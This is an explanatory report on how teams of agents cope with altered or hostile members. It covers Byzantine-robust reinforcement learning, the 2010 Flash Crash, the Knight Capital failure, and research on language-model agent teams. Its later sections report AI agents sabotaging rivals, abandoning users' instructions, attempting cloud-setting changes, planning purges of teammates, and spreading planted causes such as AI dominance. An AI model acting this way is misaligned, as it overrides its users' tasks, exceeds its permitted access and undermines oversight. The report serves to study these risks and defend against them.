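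Seven soldiers can thus beat eight in most battles if they have practised without full cooperation. Ordinary teams lose the same amount of firepower, which suggests that they collapse largely because they have learned to expect every teammate to cooperate. The teams that practised without full cooperation also learned new ways to help one another. For example, when an attack drove away the unit that heals the others, wounded soldiers went to find it and then returned to the fight.

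### Practising with teammates that may turn

Developers can prepare a team for a member that tries to mislead it by including hostile teammates in training. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) built a version of the MAPPO training algorithm that does this. One randomly chosen player is hostile from start to finish in half of the practice games, and all players are loyal in the rest. The hostile policy learns at the same time as the team, so it keeps adapting to them.

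The best response to a hostile teammate is often a poor response to a loyal one, as in the game with choices A and B. Earlier methods trained agents to do well on average across the possibilities, which leads to a compromise. Li and colleagues instead gave each agent a belief, an estimate of the probability that each teammate has turned. The agent updates this estimate as it watches the game and uses it to choose its actions.

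The principle is Bayes' rule:

*new belief = (old belief × chance of this behaviour if hostile) ÷ (overall chance of this behaviour)*

Suppose an agent initially assigns a 10% probability to a teammate being hostile, then sees that teammate leave a fight. If hostile teammates leave 80% of the time and loyal ones 10% of the time, the probability rises to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. If the teammate leaves a second fight, it rises to about 88%. Real agents do not have these percentages in advance, so a neural network learns to estimate the probability from the agent's observations.

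In the game with A and B, a player with such a belief can start with the convention and switch to random choices after the first failed round. It then earns 100 points with a loyal partner and about 50 with a hostile one. The hostile partner can avoid discovery only by cooperating, and each round it cooperates earns the team a point.

Li and colleagues tested their method on a two-player game of this kind, a food-gathering game and a StarCraft battle. They froze each trained team's policy and trained a new hostile agent to defeat it. In all three games, teams trained with their method came close to the highest possible score under attack, and did about as well as a team that knew from the start who was hostile. The researchers also tried random teammates, false observations and hostile agents trained against other teams. Averaged over all these threats, their method earned more reward than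 the alternatives, by 5.81% in the two-player game, 5.88% in the food game and 25.45% in StarCraft.

Beliefs changed how the StarCraft teams behaved. In one battle, a team trained with hostile members but without beliefs saw its hostile soldier advance. Two half-healthy soldiers fell back as if help were coming, leaving a weaker teammate exposed, and the enemy killed it at once. Soldiers with beliefs concentrated their fire, and healthy ones moved forward to protect the wounded.

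When no agent had been turned, the protected team performed about as well as one trained with ordinary MAPPO. This was partly because the researchers saved a more robust version during training only if ordinary performance had not fallen. The protection mainly made training more demanding, since a hostile policy and a belief network had to be trained as well as the team. Training also needed careful tuning, because learning could become unstable if the hostile agent changed too quickly.

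The tests favoured the team in other ways. In StarCraft, the team had four soldiers against three, so its loyal members still matched the enemy in number after one turned. The turned soldier could not shoot its teammates, and in the food game the researchers switched off collisions so that the turned agent could not block anyone's path. The tests therefore do not cover a robot that obstructs a corridor, nor do they cover an agent that is loyal at first and turns halfway through.

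Accounts also differ on how far the protection extends. The 2023 paper reported that its team withstood false observations despite having trained only against hostile actions. The 2025 study by Li and colleagues cites the same method as an example of one that resists disturbed actions but remains vulnerable to disturbed observations. A developer would therefore have to test a team against both kinds of disturbance.

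#### An agent that is hostile during training

A real attacker may also take part from the start of learning in systems where agents learn without a central program by sending their estimates to one another. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such a team generally cannot learn the best policy when it has Byzantine members. In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2026), however, the attacker can corrupt only the links between agents, and the agents can learn the correct values by checking each message against information from two links away.

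#### Good results with a hidden traitor

Checking messages does not help when the damage comes from what an agent does. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, analyse a team in which a central program plans everyone's actions but an unknown member can replace its own. The program sees its plan and the result, but not what the member actually did. Sun and Wang prove that

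*shortfall in guaranteed score = shortfall in observed score + gap between observed and guaranteed score*

The guaranteed score is what a team would still earn if the traitor did as much damage as it could. Suppose the best possible plan guarantees 60 points and the current plan guarantees only 20. If the traitor holds back and the team keeps earning 60, the observed shortfall is 0, but the gap between the two guarantees is still 40.

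The program cannot measure this gap from its records. Sun and Wang construct two situations that produce identical records, although the same plan is safe in one and unsafe in the other. With their learning method, the average observed shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of games, without the method identifying the traitor. But the method cannot remove the gap, however many games the team plays. In a simulator, developers can look for the worst case by training a hostile agent against the finished team, as Li and colleagues did. A team already in use has only its records, which don't show how much harm a traitor could do if it has held back so far.

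## A badly specified trading program and a server running old code

A financial market is not a team, because its traders do not share an objective, but many of them are programs that react to one another in fractions of a second with no central controller. One program with a badly chosen objective can disturb the rest. On 6 May 2010, a program in the American futures market followed its owner's instructions, and share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. On 1 August 2012, one of eight servers at the brokerage Knight Capital ran a function that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. No attacker had tampered with the program or the server.

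### A program that ignored price and time

The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Investors who own shares often sell E-minis as a hedge, because the sale earns money if share prices fall. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, for this purpose.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated, and their staff released a joint report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The report does not name the seller. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the press widely identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, which said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading E-minis that day and had not meant to disrupt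 the market.

According to the summary of the joint report in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price and however quickly that used up the order. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, with people entering some of the orders by hand and programs that took price and time into account as well as volume.

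A volume target is a reasonable idea in a calm market. A large seller wants to avoid swamping the buyers, and heavy trading usually means that plenty of them are present. But volume only stands in for the thing the seller cares about, much as metres travelled stand in for parcels delivered. On 6 May the two came apart in these steps:

1. Bad news about European debt had already made buyers scarce. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.
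2. The program started at 2:32. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and hold little for long, probably bought much of what it sold first. They built up about 3,300 contracts.
3. These firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts between them. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 to reduce their holdings, and in the process traded nearly 140,000.
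4. All this trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although longer-term buyers had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes.
5. With few other buyers left, the fast traders bought from and resold to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings.
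6. Standing offers to buy shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the drop.

### How a volume target feeds on itself

Suppose that other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute for their own reasons. Each contract the program sells may change hands several more times as fast traders pass it on. Let m be the total number of trades that result from one such sale, including the sale itself. Then

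*volume this minute = 10,000 + m × 0.09 × volume last minute*

The program behaves identically in all three columns below. Only the reaction of the other traders differs.

| Minute | Program sells if m = 1 | Program sells if m = 5 | Program sells if m = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,569 | 4,055 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,606 | 5,280 |
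| Time to sell 75,000 | 76 minutes | 47 minutes | 11 minutes |

Each extra contract of volume makes the program sell 0.09 more contracts in the next minute, which adds 0.09 × m to the volume. If 0.09 × m is less than 1, each addition is smaller than the last and the volume settles. When m = 5, it settles at about 18,200 contracts a minute. If 0.09 × m is more than 1, as it is once m passes 11, the volume keeps growing until the program has nothing left to sell. A developer who tested the program in a market where nobody passed contracts on would see only the results in the first column.

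The real program also sped up. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before 2:45, or 2,700 a minute, and the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes, or nearly 6,700 a minute. It is uncertain how much of this increase came from the program's own effect on volume, because the news was also making people trade. A fixed schedule of 250 contracts a minute would have taken five hours and would not have sped up as volume rose. A minimum price would have stopped the sales once the market fell below it.

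### How much of the crash to blame on the program

CME Group (2010), which operates the exchange, disputed that the program mattered so much. It said that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, and that the program made less than 5% of the sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. It also said that the program sold more than half of the contracts while the price was rising.

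The small percentages are weaker evidence than they look. When volume is rising, a program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume has a smaller share of the current minute's. If volume doubles, its share drops to 4.5%, so the loop would produce a share below 5%. Total volume also counts the same contract again each time a fast trader passes it on. The joint report gives a better measure, the net buying and selling by long-term investors. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the net sellers among these investors sold over 80,000 contracts and the net buyers bought about 50,000. The program's 35,000 contracts were roughly two-fifths of that selling and more than the gap between the two sides. Without the program there might have been no gap, though some buyers probably came in only because the price had dropped.

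CME Group's point about the recovery is harder to answer. The program sold more than twice as fast after 2:45 as before, yet the price rose, so its selling rate alone cannot explain the price. The number of buyers must also have mattered a great deal.

In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (2012, revised 2019), Kyle and Obizhaeva estimated how far a sale of this size should have moved the price, using a formula they had fitted to about 400,000 trades in American shares. They estimated a fall of 0.61%, but the price fell 5.12% in five minutes. By their estimate, sales this large happen several times a year, usually without a crash. They suggest that the price fell further this time because the program sold about 15 times faster than earlier sellers of similar amounts. If they are right, the decision to sell was harmless and the fault lay in the program's objective. Their explanation is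 still a conjecture. In their supporting model, selling 15 times faster should have a temporary effect 15 times larger, but the actual fall was only a little over eight times the estimate.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used records of every E-mini trade, including the accounts on both sides, for that day and the three days before. They found that the fast traders, the 16 most active intermediaries, never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them on any of the four days. The second-by-second relationship between their purchases and the price did not change significantly as the price fell. Slower intermediaries did change their behaviour, but even with them included, the intermediaries' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

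The fast traders seem to have helped empty the market on 6 May by doing what they had done on the previous three days, when it caused no trouble. Like the StarCraft soldiers whose learned habits worked against them, they did not need a new objective to make things worse. Kirilenko and colleagues avoid inferring causes from these patterns. Their results also give the joint report only limited independent support, because the report drew on an early version of their study.

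Another explanation is that trading between markets broke down. Some traders had been buying E-minis while selling the matching shares, which spread the selling over a much larger market. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, present what they call suggestive evidence that this trade failed, leaving the seller dependent on buyers in the E-mini market. The same program might have done much less damage if the trade had continued.

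Accounts differ on how the program sold. The data company Nanex argued that the program never sold to standing offers to buy and only waited for buyers to come to it, which would have pushed the price down less. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a finding by Menkveld and Yueshen that half the program's orders were market orders, which take the best available price at once.

In 2015 the CFTC brought a case against Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader it accused of placing deceptive orders in the E-mini market on the day of the crash. A trader can make sellers seem more numerous by placing large sell orders and cancelling them before anyone accepts. Programs that read the list of standing orders may then lower their own prices. In this account, an agent with a hostile objective fed false information to the others, as the dishonest robots did in the tile experiments. But proving the deception would not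 show that it caused the crash, and the selling program's rule would still have been badly chosen.

CME Group (2015) responded to the case by repeating its view that the futures market had not caused the crash, and said regulators had reached the same conclusion. That is hard to reconcile with the joint report, which describes the first of two crises as starting in the E-mini. CME Group also runs the market, so it had an interest in the answer.

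When the joint report came out, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in a statement called *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". The evidence mostly supports him. Stopping the program at 2:32 would probably have prevented a fall of that size that afternoon, but the same program might well have sold its contracts on a calmer day without anyone noticing.

### One server out of eight

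Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American shares. Its SMARS system, which ran on eight servers, split incoming orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how one server came to behave differently from the other seven.

SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which sent out small orders until a counter showed that they had filled the original one. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to another part of the system, which meant that Power Peg, if it ran again, would keep sending orders after the original one had been filled. Knight did not test Power Peg again after the change.

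In July 2012, Knight added code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician installed the code on seven servers and missed the eighth. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

On 1 August the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth server the same flag started Power Peg. That server's code had not changed, but the flag's meaning had changed on the other seven, which made the eighth server the altered member of the group.

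In about 45 minutes, Power Peg processed 212 customer orders and produced over four million trades, or roughly 19,000 per order. The trades covered 154 stocks and more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. It lost over $460 million.

The damage did not depend on a feedback loop. Power Peg would have kept sending orders however other traders reacted, and the other seven servers did not respond to the eighth. Knight's trades still moved prices by more than 10% in 37 stocks where they made up over half of all trading, and some other investors got worse prices as a result.

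#### A repair that spread the fault

Knight's staff tried to find the problem while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Undoing the latest change is a common first response to a software failure, but here only the new code was keeping Power Peg switched off. Further flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too, which the SEC found made the problem worse.

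The faulty behaviour thus spread from one server to the others through a human decision, without any message between the machines. The SEC's order does not separate the losses before and after the attempted repair, so the eighth server's own share is unknown. Seven servers had the new code and worked, while the eighth lacked it and failed. The staff could have compared them if they had known that the servers differed.

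From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Another part of the system recorded that the customers' orders were already complete, but this information never reached SMARS. Senior staff also saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders.

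The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident. It also criticised how Knight had handled an earlier failure, in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight had fixed that system without checking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The firm paid $12 million to settle the case, which was the first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets (SEC, 2013).

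### What a trading halt can stop

The safeguard that interrupted the 2010 crash was designed to stop a different feedback loop, one driven by stop orders. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next stop order. As Kirilenko and colleagues explain, CME Group's system pauses trading when a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini's price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. An auction then sets the price at which trading resumes.

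The five-second pause on 6 May had little direct effect on the selling program, which measured volume over a minute and went on to sell faster than before. But during the pause the fast traders could not pass contracts to one another, and buyers could place orders without the price moving away from them. The joint report found that pressure to sell eased and interest in buying grew. The price might have started rising without the pause, but it had been dropping by more than 1% every ten seconds until trading stopped.

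Pauses by individual traders had the opposite effect. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had set their programs to stop after a sharp price move so that staff could check why. Each pause was sensible by itself, and one firm's withdrawal would hardly have affected the market. But when many firms withdrew at about 2:45, just as the E-mini was starting to recover, some shares had almost no buyers left. Orders to sell at any price then matched placeholder offers to buy that nobody had expected to use, some as low as one cent. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, found that the most extreme price moves are partly explained by trading being split among many venues.

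A halt that stops everyone at once avoids this problem, because nobody can trade against the placeholders while the real buyers are away. The market-wide halts that existed in 2010 did not trigger on 6 May. Within weeks, the SEC and the exchanges began a trial of halts for single stocks, which stopped trading everywhere for five minutes if the price had moved by 10% in the previous five minutes.

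Such a halt would have been a poor remedy for Knight. Many of the 154 stocks might never have moved far enough to trigger it, and Power Peg would have carried on once trading resumed, because it had no counter to register when an order was complete. The SEC pointed instead to controls inside the firm, such as comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it, and automatically blocking new orders once the firm had too much money at risk, even if nobody knew which server was at fault.

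## A team of coding agents in which one is given a new cause

Unlike Knight's eight servers, language-model agents can persuade one another, because they coordinate in ordinary sentences and whatever one agent writes becomes part of the context of the agent that reads it. An altered agent in such a team may therefore give the others a new objective, as well as obstruct them or send them false reports.

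*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of six agents that write software together. Each agent takes the next subtask from a shared list when it is free. The agents work on the same computer, so they can read and change one another's files. They can also send private messages, which appear in the recipient's context at the start of its next turn. Standing instructions at the top of each agent's context describe its role and tools. Each agent also keeps notes in a memory file, because they are all it has to go on if its context is cleared.

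Larger teams work in much the same way. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own computer, and they coordinated and reviewed one another's findings on a shared forum.

### A member that makes mistakes

An altered agent can harm a team like this without persuading the other agents to adopt its cause. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested this in 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models. In six existing designs for agent teams, they rewrote one member's role so that it kept doing its job but introduced subtle errors. In other runs, they left the role alone and put errors into the member's messages. The other members did not know about the changes.

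| Structure | How the members work together | Average fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |
| Flat | The agents exchange messages as equals | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | One agent oversees others that also discuss the task among themselves | 5.5% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the overseeing agent sees. In one of the hierarchical teams, two debaters propose answers and a judge chooses between them, so the judge usually sees a sound answer next to the faulty one. In a linear team, the tester receives one version of the code and has nothing to compare it with. If a judge recognised the better of two answers four times in five, a faulty debater would spoil one result in five, whereas a faulty coder in a linear team would spoil every result that the tester failed to repair.

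The ranking was the same for both models and both ways of introducing errors, but the size of the gaps is less certain. One of the two linear teams and one of the two flat teams did only coding, which suffered far more from a faulty member (22.6%) than translation did (4.7%). One flat team had only two members, so the faulty one was half the team.

Rewriting one agent's role to tell it to make mistakes did more harm with the better model. Performance fell by 11.4% with GPT-3.5 and by 18.2% with GPT-4o. The altered GPT-3.5 agents gradually lost track of the instruction because their teammates kept asking for corrections and they prioritized the newer requests. GPT-4o followed the altered role more faithfully.

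Huang and colleagues then added an agent that reviewed and corrected messages, and told every member that it could challenge the messages it received. In one linear and one flat team, the two measures together recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. The reviewer gives a linear team some of the protection of a hierarchy, but everyone also comes to depend on it. If the reviewer's objective drifts, like that of the verifier that started rejecting sound work, someone else needs to notice.

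### A member that stalls

A member can also stop a team by being unhelpful, without making any errors. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes scheduling tests in which a professor's agent had to arrange a 30-minute meeting with several teaching assistants, each represented by their own agent. One assistant's agent had the objective of preventing the meeting. It answered every message promptly and always gave an excuse.

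With three assistants in a group chat, honest agents booked the meeting in 90% of runs. When one assistant stalled, the success rate dropped to 0% if the professor's agent ran on GPT-5.4 and to 30% if it ran on Claude Opus 4.8. With five assistants, one stalling assistant reduced the rate from 60% to 10% with GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 50% with Claude Opus 4.8. Each percentage comes from about ten runs, so only the large differences mean much.

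In failed runs, the GPT-5.4 agent often booked a time with the assistants who were free, then cancelled it when the staller raised a conflict or asked for a postponement. The Claude agent often booked nothing and waited for the human professor to decide whether to go ahead. In successful runs, the professor's agent booked a time within the week before asking about postponing.

Waiting for the professor was reasonable, and an assistant who really was busy might have sent the same messages as the staller. Chugh and colleagues attribute the failure to the task, which did not specify how many assistants had to attend or who could postpone the meeting. A rule such as "book it if two of the three can come" would have made stalling much harder.

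Honest agents also failed to book meetings often enough that an unbooked meeting was poor evidence of stalling. When the agents used one-to-one messages and kept each conversation in a separate context, the Claude agent never arranged a meeting with three or more honest assistants. It could not combine what it had learned in different conversations. Giving it a single context for all its conversations raised its success rate with seven assistants from 0% to 90%.

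### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The honest scheduling agents mistook the staller for a busy colleague. Anthropic found the opposite mistake in groups of three Claude agents running on the same model. Each agent was told to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Over the next four hours, each kept finding that something had undone its work.

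With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs per model either ended with one agent locking the others out or did not end. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out and then let them back in.

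All three agents were unaltered and were doing what their users had asked. The conflict came from the combination of their instructions. An investigator who found only the disguised code and the disabled accounts might easily conclude that an attacker had taken over one of the agents.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents reached a truce by agreeing to test which language gave the fastest program, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions. This was a sensible way to end the fight, but two of the three agents had changed their objective by agreement with other agents. In many of the successful truces across the models, the agents asked a human to step in.

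### Giving one agent a cause to spread

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos and colleagues rewrote one agent's standing instructions to give it a cause and tell it to win over its five teammates. It could send messages but not touch the files or write code. The teammates began with ordinary coding tasks, and each agent had 30 turns.

The researchers used two causes they considered benign, the welfare of whales and the welfare of AI systems. They also used two they considered harmful, the global dominance of one country (China, America or Germany in different runs) and the dominance of AI systems over humans. They use the term "mind virus" for an idea that leads its adopters to pass it on. The texts they planted had already done well in trials with Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results show what an agent can achieve with tested persuasive text. An agent that picked up an odd cause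 by accident would probably be much less effective.

#### Judging adoption from the memory files

An agent may go along with a teammate's talk about whales just to be polite. To distinguish this from adopting the cause, the researchers told each ordinary agent at the end that its context was about to be cleared and gave it one last turn to write down what mattered to it. Another language model scored the final memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as adoption. An agent that only retold a story about whales scored 1. To score 3, it had to add something of its own, such as a plan or a tool for protecting whales.

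The researchers had tried two other measures. Scores based on the whole conversation were unreliable, because agents sometimes voiced support for the cause in messages without adopting it. Asking the agents questions afterwards confused some of the models.

Memory files have weaknesses too. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote nothing in its file in the AI welfare tests, which Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute mainly to limited ability. Some Gemini agents filled theirs with grand claims, in the style of science fiction, about hidden signals and self-healing programs. Such a file is weak evidence of what an agent has done but better evidence of what it may do next, because the agent will read the file when it restarts with an empty context.

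#### Which models took up which causes

The table shows the results for one harmful and one benign cause when the altered agent could message everyone.

| Model | Dominance of AI over humans | Welfare of AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | Spread |
| Qwen 3.5 32B | Spread | Spread |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Spread | Nothing written to memory |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Did not spread | Spread |
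| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Did not spread | Spread |
| GPT-5.4 | Did not spread | Spread |

Harmful causes generally spread less well than benign ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that more capable models may resist harmful causes better, but Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model and resisted completely. They chose the harmful texts for their effect on Gemini 3 Flash, and a text chosen for GPT-5.4 might have worked better on that model. The evidence of resistance is stronger for Claude Haiku 4.5, because the researchers looked for harmful texts that worked on it and found none.

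Even benign causes drew the team away from its work. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that had been writing a toolkit began discussing whales, then planned a project to record and translate whale calls. One of the agents that had started with an ordinary coding task sent others a technical description of sperm whale clicks. The agents also planned to contact whale researchers, but had no access to e-mail.

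#### What the converted agents did

In a run with Gemini 3 Flash in which the altered agent's cause was AI dominance, the ordinary agents stopped their coding tasks and asked the altered agent what to do next. They wrote manifestos into the shared files and added a line to a start-up file so that a slogan would keep appearing. They also tried to change settings on the cloud service that hosted their computer. This was the most serious action the researchers saw, and it occurred in one of 20 trials. Much more often, agents wrote files that preserved or spread the message. None of this caused harm outside the test.

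Agents that adopted a harmful cause also turned against teammates that had not. In one run, an agent declared a teammate hostile and told others to lock it out of the code. In another, with the Chinese cause, an agent reported that the network was 83% pure (five of six agents) and proposed ignoring or overwriting anything the sixth wrote. Such plans were fairly common with Gemini 3 Flash. Some came from exchanges with the altered agent, and others from pairs of agents that had both started with the team's original objective.

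The researchers had not asked for these purges and describe them as emergent, but the planted texts helped lead to them. The text for AI dominance described agents that kept working on their assignments as disloyal and included threats against them. The converted agents extended this hostility to named teammates and worked out what to do about them. Testing a text that promoted the same cause without the threats would show how much of the hostility comes from the cause itself.

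#### One step removed from the altered agent

Papadopoulos and colleagues used two topologies. In the first, which produced the results above, the altered agent could message all five teammates throughout the run. Much of the adoption therefore came from its direct influence, and it could keep reminding its converts of the cause.

In the second topology, the altered agent could message only one teammate, which could message the other four. Adoption was much lower because the cause usually did not get past this go-between. In some trials the go-between did convert others, so the cause could spread indirectly. The planted texts had proved effective only in the first topology, and texts chosen for the second might have spread further.

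A go-between would not have protected the others in a group of robots that average their opinions, because each robot passes on a little of the altered opinion whether or not it has been persuaded. A language-model agent that has heard about whales, by contrast, may go back to its coding task and never mention them.

### How the content changes along a chain

To study longer paths, Papadopoulos and colleagues connected agents in pairs. A converted agent and an ordinary one exchanged messages for ten turns each, and then both lost their context. If the ordinary agent's files now contained something likely to make it pass the message on, it met a new agent in the next round. The agent could edit one file whose text became part of its standing instructions. OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal AI agents, also gives agents such a file.

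The first texts tested came from the coding team. AI dominance and German dominance failed at the first meeting, and the whale cause lasted only a few meetings. AI welfare, Chinese dominance and American dominance lasted all ten rounds, but the converted agents' answers to questions designed to bring out the cause showed little of it, and less as the chain went on.

New texts chosen for the chains did better. Some kept their content through ten rounds, but others drifted badly. A message about American dominance turned into advice about depending on Linux. One about the rights of AI systems became a custom of treating the next agent as a real mind, with no mention of rights. One about the superiority of machines became a promise to keep a set of rules going until humans decided what to do with them.

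Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons for the drift. Agents often mixed the new message with their original instructions, which told them to be helpful and careful. They also retold the message in their own words, and each retelling tended to make it more acceptable. Messages that agents copied word for word kept their content much better.

The instruction to pass the message on survived these changes, partly because the experiment was designed so that any agent whose files no longer contained such an instruction dropped out of the chain. The share of successful meetings also did not fall as the message's content faded, which is more informative. An investigator who looked for the original cause in late members of the chain might find almost nothing, even though the message was spreading as fast as before.

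### When each convert makes more than one other

Like the false notice about the west wing, a message dies out if each convert makes, on average, fewer than one other. Suppose each adopter reaches d agents that have not yet heard the message, and each of these adopts it with probability q. The average number of new adopters per adopter is then

*d × q*

One altered agent produces dq adopters in the first round on average. Each of those produces another dq, which makes (dq)² in the second round, (dq)³ in the third, and so on. If dq is less than 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the total, including the altered agent, is

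*1 + dq + (dq)² + (dq)³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − dq)*

If dq is greater than 1, each round is on average larger than the last, and the total keeps growing until no new agents are left to reach. The tipping point is therefore dq = 1. Papadopoulos and colleagues state the same rule in terms of contacts, saying that a message tends to spread exponentially once each adopter meets more than 1/q others.

If each adopter reaches two other agents and 40% of those agents adopt the message, dq is 0.8 and the total number of adopters averages 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5. At 60% adoption, dq rises to 1.2.

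| Round | New adopters if dq = 0.8 | New adopters if dq = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 38 |
| Total after 20 rounds, with the altered agent | 5 | 225 |

A test that stopped after the first round would hardly distinguish the two cases. Chance also matters while few agents have adopted the message. With two contacts and a 60% chance of adoption, both contacts refuse 16% of the time, and the message eventually dies out in about 44% of cases even though dq is above 1. A single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe.

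The chain experiments give realistic values for q. In one set, the message asked agents to do something specific, from advertising a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. A converted agent that had put the message in its standing instructions converted the next agent 55% of the time. One that had saved it in another file did so only 17% of the time, mostly because it never brought the subject up. By the 1/q rule, the first kind of agent needs two contacts for the message to grow, and the second kind needs six. If half the agents in a network ran on an immune model, the first kind's rate would drop to about 28%, and it would need four contacts.

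The rule assumes that later agents are like earlier ones and that there are always new agents to reach. In a team of six, converts are soon writing to teammates that have already adopted or refused the message, so the rule matters mainly for large networks. The value of q can also change. In the researchers' chains of 20 rounds, a few accidentally altered versions of two of the messages spread better than the originals.

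This route needs far fewer altered agents than the conformist groups that De Marzo and colleagues tested, because each converted agent tries to persuade others instead of only adding one more opinion to a list. The message is also harder to remove, and Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that operators might have to reset most of the converted agents at once to keep it from returning.

### What stopped it

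Agents with coding tasks spread the messages less than idle ones, mainly because a converted agent turned to its old project files and failed to pass the message on. Telling agents that they were meeting others through a social network also reduced spread considerably, because it made them trust the messages less. The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the researchers put the message directly into its own standing instructions, and it warned the other agent. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to convert as Claude Haiku 4.5, although it had resisted the cause of AI dominance in the coding team.

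A search of about 1.4 million posts made up to mid-March 2026 on Moltbook, the social platform for AI agents, found no clear case of such a chain. Around 2,000 of the posts were attempts to start one. In nearly every campaign, a few accounts wrote most of the posts. One campaign relied on seven accounts that posted at regular intervals, probably under one person's control. Some other agents followed the posts' instructions, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts did. A mock religion lasted slightly longer without its main promoter, perhaps with help from humans who found it funny. In tests on a private copy of Moltbook, no message converted a second agent through posts alone.

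The most effective protection was a short paragraph in the agents' standing instructions. It warned them that self-spreading ideas exist and told them to refuse any request that asks them both to do something and to pass the request on. In the chains, this completely stopped the messages from spreading. Some of the warned agents persuaded the sender to delete the message from its instructions.

Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried more than 150 new messages against warned agents, and none got further than the first recipient. The test used only Claude Haiku 4.5 and messages containing a request for a specific action. They accept that a more sophisticated attack might succeed, such as one that first gets an agent to disregard its standing instructions. They expect the defender to have the advantage for now, because a message tends to stop spreading unless it includes a clear request to pass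 it on, and that request makes the message easy to recognise.

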